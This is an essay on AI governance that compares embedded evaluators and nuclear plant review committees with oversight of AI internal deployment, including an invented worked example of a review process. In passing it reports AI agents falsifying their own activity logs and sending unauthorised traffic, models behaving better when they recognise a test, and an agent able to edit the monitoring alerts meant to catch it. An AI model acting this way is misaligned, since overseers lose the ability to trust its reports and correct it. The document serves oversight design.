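Developers have started letting outsiders work inside their companies. OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. The four organisations will examine how well OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. The protocols cover secure on-site access, conversations with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication.

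Like a nuclear plant's independent safety engineering group, these assessors work close to the evidence, but they are not employed by the company they assess. It is too early to know whether they will find problems that the company missed, or what will happen if they do.

The White House has encouraged similar steps. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits would be internal and external, and that the government was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves", which is a fair description until the accord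 has legal force.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposal would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in the laboratories with access like that of employees. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development, and says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

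The waiting period would be the biggest change to internal deployment. Under its present policy, Anthropic can publish its analysis of a riskier internal model a month after recognising the risk. A wait of two or three months would give reviewers time to study the model before it had much influence on its successor. It would also put a company at a disadvantage to competitors abroad that did not have to wait.

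Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic can afford embedded evaluators and a long risk report, while a start-up with 30 employees probably cannot. A rule that applied to both would therefore protect Anthropic from competition.

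Sacks's objection, however, is mainly about which companies the law should cover. SB 53 already limits its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. A law with a similar threshold would mostly affect Anthropic and its largest rivals. The objection would still apply if those companies also wrote the tests, chose the evaluators and decided what the evaluators could publish.

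## Which committee features could carry over to AI deployment decisions

No published proposal appears to use a nuclear plant's two review committees as a model for an AI company. Several authors have suggested bodies that resemble one or the other, but they borrow mostly from corporate auditing, banking and laboratory safety. Their proposals include only some of the features that matter at a plant.

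### What other authors have proposed

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are often about bombs and treaties rather than power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and domestic safety regulation is only one of the four areas they cover. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

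A few authors look at civilian nuclear power. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) study industry safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests independent assessments of an AI developer's safety culture, like those that visiting international experts carry out at nuclear plants. These proposals cover the industry or the company as a whole and do not specify who should sit on a committee or what it must read.

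*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes the closest match to a plant's two levels of review. An internal deployment team would test a model before staff used it, set limits on access and write a report. A separate board, preferably of outside experts, would then decide whether the company could use the model internally, and who could use it for what. The proposal draws mainly on US rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides, though it also cites the federal reactor regulations.

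*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the choices a company would face in setting up a board, including its size, quorum and pay, and whether its decisions are binding. It also describes two failures. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

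Other authors propose internal auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that directors need auditors because they work part time and depend on what executives tell them. An auditor can tell directors how far to trust a risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. The paper concedes that audits cause friction, that management may capture the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works out the staffing, the schedule and the auditors' access to secrets.

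The main dispute is about reviewers' power. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent for embedding outside evaluators at AI companies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) responds that a bank does not control its supervisor's pay, and that the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. An evaluator with only a desk in the building has neither that independence nor that authority. The objection is fair, and it also applies to most US nuclear review boards, since the company pays their members and can refuse their advice. Three of the four people who wrote *Who Can Say No?* disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the subject.

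The table shows which features have some support from these authors. Every comparison below with a particular plant is an inference from the nuclear record, as is any feature marked "nuclear record only".

| Feature | Closest proposal for AI |
|---|---|
| Two levels of review | *AI Behind Closed Doors*: a deployment team and a board above it |
| Written list of what must come to review | Rosenbacke and colleagues, in part: a short list of actions that a supervisor could stop |
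| Screening test for changes | Nuclear record only |
| Cap on line managers in the quorum | Nuclear record only, though Schuett and colleagues discuss quorums |
| Required disciplines | Schuett and colleagues: technical, ethical and legal expertise |
| Outside members | *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Schuett and colleagues |
| Written notice of overruled advice | Rosenbacke and colleagues: a record naming whoever overrode a warning |
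| Full-time engineers with a separate reporting line | The two papers on internal audit, and Amodei's embedded evaluators |
| Rules the company cannot loosen alone | Rosenbacke and colleagues: a contract first, then a law |

### Two levels of review

The people who understand a system best usually have a deadline to meet, so a second level of review can add people who know less about the system but don't have that deadline. At an AI developer, an internal committee could review proposals every week, before anyone acts on them. An outside board could review the committee's work, serious incidents and trends.

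*AI Behind Closed Doors* would give the upper committee more power than nuclear plants do, because its board would decide whether internal deployment goes ahead. That makes sense for a new and much stronger model, but less so for the fiftieth change to a tool, which a board of outsiders would either delay or approve without reading it.

The nuclear evidence for a second level of review is mixed. Salem had three committees when its breakers failed, and the offsite board at Davis-Besse relied on the plant's own explanation of the fouled coolers. A second committee adds little if it reads the same summaries as the first. An outside board at an AI company would need direct access to test results, activity logs and engineers.

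### A written list of what must be reviewed

Without a list, executives decide when to ask for advice, and Axon's did not consult the ethics board before announcing the school drones. A developer's list might include:

- the first internal use of a new model, and every public release;
- new tools or permissions for a model already in use;
- switching off or weakening a safeguard or monitor, even for a test or for one group of users;
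- a safety repair that managers have postponed twice;
- any letter to a regulator that defends keeping a model in use.

The third item would have covered OpenAI's cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. It would also have covered the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor accounts, if someone had known the filters were off. The last two items come from Davis-Besse, where neither committee had a clear duty to examine why the access openings were repeatedly postponed or to review the company's letters to the NRC.

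A list of subjects for review is one of the better-supported features, and it takes very little effort to write. But it covers only what its writers thought of, so the reviewers should also be able to choose some subjects themselves.

### A screening test for changes

Engineers at an AI company may change a model's instructions, tools or permissions many times a day, and no committee could discuss every change. They would use a short form, like the one for 50.59 screening, to identify the changes that need a full review.

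Nuclear experience supports screening changes to decide which need review, but also shows how screening can fail. At Salem, work orders were wrongly labelled, so independent reviewers did not check work on the breakers that shut down the reactor. A developer should have someone outside the sponsor's department sign every form marked "no review needed". The full-time engineers should also recheck some of those forms, concentrating on changes to permissions, training code and monitoring, because a random sample would probably miss the rare serious error.

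### Who may vote

A plant's offsite board caps the number of line managers so that the people responsible for output can't win every vote. At an AI developer, a line manager would be anyone whose targets depend on training or releasing a model on time. Job titles don't reliably identify these people, because a head of safety whose bonus depends on the launch date is under the same pressure as a head of product.

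The cap is less effective at an AI company if most employees own shares. A launch that raises the company's value then benefits nearly every committee member, including those with no role in the project. Only outsiders without a financial stake avoid that problem.

There is little direct evidence that the cap works. The investigators at Davis-Besse did not blame the offsite board's membership, and nobody has compared plants with and without a cap. The argument for the cap is arithmetical, but it is easy enough to adopt on that basis, as long as the company applies it to everyone who votes.

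Requiring particular disciplines on the committee has more support. After the failures at Salem, the NRC staff wanted an instrument specialist to read the printout from every reactor trip, because the operations staff had missed what it showed. Schuett and colleagues expect most ethics boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, but a deployment committee needs narrower categories. If a proposal depends on a monitoring system, the quorum should include someone who can read that system's logs. If a proposal raises the risk of biological weapons, the committee should not decide on it until a biologist can take part.

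### Outside members

Insiders tend to share assumptions, and an outsider can ask about things they have stopped noticing. The best AI evidence comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. Outside reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings" in the argument. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field, so insiders at another company might well have made the same mistakes.

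Outsiders also identified problems in two of the nuclear cases. NRC inspectors asked the question that exposed Salem's first breaker failure, and INPO described Peach Bottom's decline accurately. But at Davis-Besse, the offsite board typically stayed away during outages, the only time anyone could see the reactor head. The equivalent mistake at an AI company would be to invite outsiders only after testing had finished. Outsiders should watch some of the tests and choose a few of the tests themselves.

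Members also need protection from the company that appoints them. Schuett and colleagues think a company should not be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Constellation's rules for its offsite board neither limit removal in this way nor set fixed terms.

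Pay is harder to get right. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, while members of Meta's board reportedly receive six-figure sums. A low fee makes members less dependent on the company but will not buy much of an expert's time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the laboratories pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own supervisors directly.

### Written notice of overruled advice

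An executive who rejects advice in private can later describe it as a minor comment. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to name anyone who overrode a warning. They would withhold from the public the names of those who raised it, so that junior staff could object more safely. Reviewers would later check whether the decision-maker had answered the warning in writing, rather than whether the decision had turned out well.

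The timing of the notice matters as much as its content. The 24-hour notice at nuclear plants can arrive after the disputed work has ended. Software agents can do a great deal in 24 hours, so an AI company would need to hold the change until someone more senior had replied. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), required the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer to share a decision to deploy with the directors and the trust "before moving forward".

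No published nuclear case shows the notice preventing an accident. At Davis-Besse, the safety engineering group had doubts about postponing the access openings but eventually agreed, so there was no disagreement to report. An AI company could keep such doubts from going unreported by letting a single committee member send a concern to the outside board's chairperson, who could dismiss a weak one the same day.

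### Full-time engineers who report elsewhere

A part-time board cannot rerun a test or follow a recurring fault for months. The 2023 paper on internal audit also points out that the people who evaluate a model often built it too. A small permanent team could repeat important tests, inspect the logs and check that repairs worked, as the independent safety engineering groups were supposed to do at nuclear plants.

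Gomez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists. The company can then keep its most sensitive information with employees and still get an independent opinion on the rest. They also distinguish between audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. An audit of a model goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, while an audit of who can override a release decision stays useful for much longer.

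Such a team can fail, as it did at Davis-Besse, where its engineers backed down and the company later disbanded the group. The team at an AI developer should therefore report to the directors and put its objections in writing, and no executive should be able to abolish it alone. An article in Lawfare makes the related argument that people in this role at AI companies should have protections like those of independent government agencies.

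### Rules the company cannot loosen alone

A developer that writes its own safety framework can rewrite it when a rule becomes inconvenient. Nuclear licensees had less freedom to do this. Even after the committee rules were removed from the licence, licensees needed the NRC's approval to weaken them. When AmerGen tried to abolish a separate safety review at two plants, the NRC made AmerGen's successor keep the text on that review.

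No agency has that power over AI frameworks in the United States. Another article in Lawfare suggests an industry body with binding rules that the government can approve and modify, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. Most leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but according to the article, the forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

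Until there is such a body, a company could bind itself by contract to an outside board. Schuett and colleagues point out that the board could not force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract. Such a contract is weaker than a licence condition but stronger than a policy that the directors can quickly change.

The nuclear record also shows that fixed rules should leave out some details. Niagara Mohawk needed licence amendments partly because its rules named particular executives. An AI company's fixed rules should establish the two bodies, set their quorums and require notice when their advice is overruled, but the tests should stay easy to improve.

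### An illustrative change to an AI model

The following company and its numbers are invented, and the procedure adapts the nuclear rules.

In the spring, a developer released a model that can suggest changes to software, with a person approving each one. In the autumn, the head of infrastructure wants to let the model work alone inside the company, where it would change internal code, start computing jobs and launch copies of itself to share the work. The sponsor argues that the model passed its safety review before release and has caused no trouble since.

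That argument does not account for the difference between the two uses. The spring review assumed that a person would check every change, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a developer's own staff can alter a model's instructions and tools, and can have AI systems call on other systems with little human oversight.

The screening form asks whether the proposal would do any of the following:

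1. let the model take a new type of action without a person's approval;
2. remove or weaken a safeguard that the last safety review relied on;
3. give the model access to systems that train, test or monitor AI models;
4. make mistakes harder to reverse, or let one mistake spread through many copies;
5. use the model in conditions outside those of its last tests;
6. replace a test or a pass mark from the last review.

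The first five answers are yes, and one yes would have been enough to send the proposal to the internal committee. The third is easy to miss because the code for the company's monitoring system is in the same repository as its ordinary build tools.

The committee has nine seats: infrastructure, product, model training, security, alignment research, monitoring, misuse prevention, legal and internal audit. The first three count as line management. A valid vote needs six members, including those for security, alignment research and monitoring. Line managers must make up less than half of the voters.

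| Working day | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screening form and proposal | Head of infrastructure, with a reviewer from another department |
| 2–5 | Tests in an isolated copy of the company's systems | Full-time safety engineers, who report to the directors |
| 6 | Members receive the proposal and test results, two working days before the meeting | Committee's coordinator |
| 8 | Committee votes, and an executive accepts or rejects its advice | Internal committee, then the chief technology officer |
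| 9 | Written notice of the disagreement, within 24 hours | Head of security, who chairs the committee |
| 11 | Outside board meets by secure link, within two working days of the notice | Outside board |
| 12 | Written decision and reasons go to the directors | Chief executive |
| 15 | Earliest start, after the directors have had two full working days | Head of infrastructure |

Seven committee members attend the meeting. The head of infrastructure presents the proposal and does not vote, which leaves six voters, two of them line managers. The member for monitoring asks whether the model could edit the alerts meant to catch its mistakes, and the safety engineers confirm that it could.

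The committee votes 4–2 to approve the tools with three conditions. No more than 20 copies of the model may run at once, its permissions expire after 60 days, and it may not work on the monitoring code until it completes a ten-day trial on a duplicate. The chief technology officer accepts the first two conditions but rejects the third, because separating the monitoring code from the build tools would take a month.

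The tools stay off while the dispute goes to the outside board. The board has five outsiders and two employees who are not line managers. Five members make a quorum, so at least three outsiders must be present. Four outsiders and one employee attend, and they vote 4–1 to support the trial.

The chief executive compromises by shortening the trial to five days. This overrules part of the board's advice, so the written decision must state the advice, the reasons for departing from it and the name of the person responsible. The directors can step in before the tools start. If they don't, the trial begins on day 15, and the model cannot change the real monitoring code until it has passed.

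Without a dispute, the decision would have taken eight days. The extra week is a drawback, and the head of infrastructure will probably complain about it. But the dispute brought a question about the alerts to people with the authority to act while the model still had no access to the alerts.

Once the tools are running, the company needs a record of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than it needs, and an expiry date. A separate system should record what each agent does, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the 2026 incident. Turning tools off should also be much easier than turning them on, so any engineer on the monitoring team could suspend them at once, but only the committee could let them resume.

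### A moving baseline

The screening form in the example compares the proposal with "the last safety review". The equivalent at a nuclear plant is the safety analysis report, which describes a largely fixed design, but an AI developer has no baseline that stable.

A safety case could fill part of the gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties a safety case's argument to "a given operational context". A developer could list the assumptions behind that argument, such as which tools the model has, who can use it and which monitors are running. Engineers could then check a proposed change against the list.

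The outside review of Google DeepMind's case shows the limits of this approach. If the original argument has gaps, a change can be consistent with all of its assumptions and still be unsafe. Engineers also cannot calculate what a model will do with a new tool the way they can calculate how much radiation escapes if a valve opens 15 seconds late.

People may also discover a dangerous ability long after release, even if nobody has changed the model. Nuclear plants face a similar problem. At Davis-Besse, the steel was corroding while the written safety analysis stayed the same. For AI, permissions should expire and the company should redo the whole analysis at fixed intervals, even if no single change seems to require it.

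### Models that change in weeks

Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, based on 2024 data. Constellation's offsite board only has to meet every six months. If an AI company's review board met on that schedule, the company could release a model and replace it between two meetings.

To speed up reviews, the internal committee could meet weekly, and two members of the outside board could be on call at any time, with access to the logs and test results. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that cannot call urgent meetings itself will not be able to respond to emergencies, and that a very high quorum can leave a board unable to decide anything. If a project must wait for the board's review, a missing quorum would stop it, which gives the company a good reason to help members attend.

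A committee can't act quickly on a problem that nobody reports to it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A weekly committee could have met eight times in between without hearing about the traffic.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long a model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. They accept that the ratio of these two times does not measure safety, and that companies will try to manipulate both numbers. Their more useful idea is "review debt", the questions about one model that are still open when work on the next begins. A committee could keep a list of those questions and decide in advance which ones must be closed first.

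### Disputed measurements

A nuclear reviewer can compare a calculated dose with a legal limit. AI reviewers have no agreed unit for the risk that a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, and two competent teams may disagree about what a test shows, so committee members may vote according to how optimistic they are in general.

Nuclear figures can also be badly wrong, as the official estimate of trip failures was for Salem, so the gap is narrower than it looks. When reviewers at AI companies distrust a number, they should ask what would happen if it were wrong, as good reviewers at plants do. They can also set the pass mark before the test and record the minority's view alongside the result.

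A capable AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, a problem that does not arise when a nuclear plant tests a pump. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that checklists fail if the system under review can read them and plan around them. A developer can respond by keeping some tests secret from the teams that train the model and by monitoring its behaviour in ordinary use. Neither method is certain to work, so a committee should give less weight to a model passing a test than a plant would give to a pump passing one.

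### Too few experts, and too many secrets

Few outsiders are qualified to judge a powerful model, and many of them have worked for a leading developer or will want to later. Five companies with five outsiders each would need 25 people, but 13 would be enough if each person could serve on two boards. Schuett and colleagues suggest that one external board could serve several companies and gain more experience that way.

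However, sharing committee members between companies makes it harder to keep information secret. An engineer from another utility can look at a vibrating pump without learning much of commercial value, but an expert who reviews two rival AI developers may see both companies' training methods. Some of what the expert sees could also help an attacker.

Gomez and colleagues list several ways to limit the danger, including varying the level of access by auditor, using secure rooms, and setting access to expire. A company could also require members to wait a year before working for a competitor. These measures help, but they also let a company withhold the evidence that matters most. The outside board should therefore record every request the company refuses, with the reason, and send that record to the directors.

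The board can do most of its work without access to the model or its training code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the necessary information under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In the worked example, the outside board could have reached its decision from a list of the model's permissions, the safety engineers' test report and the committee's minutes. To resolve a dispute about whether the model was hiding its abilities, the board would need at least one member with direct access to the model and enough time to use it.
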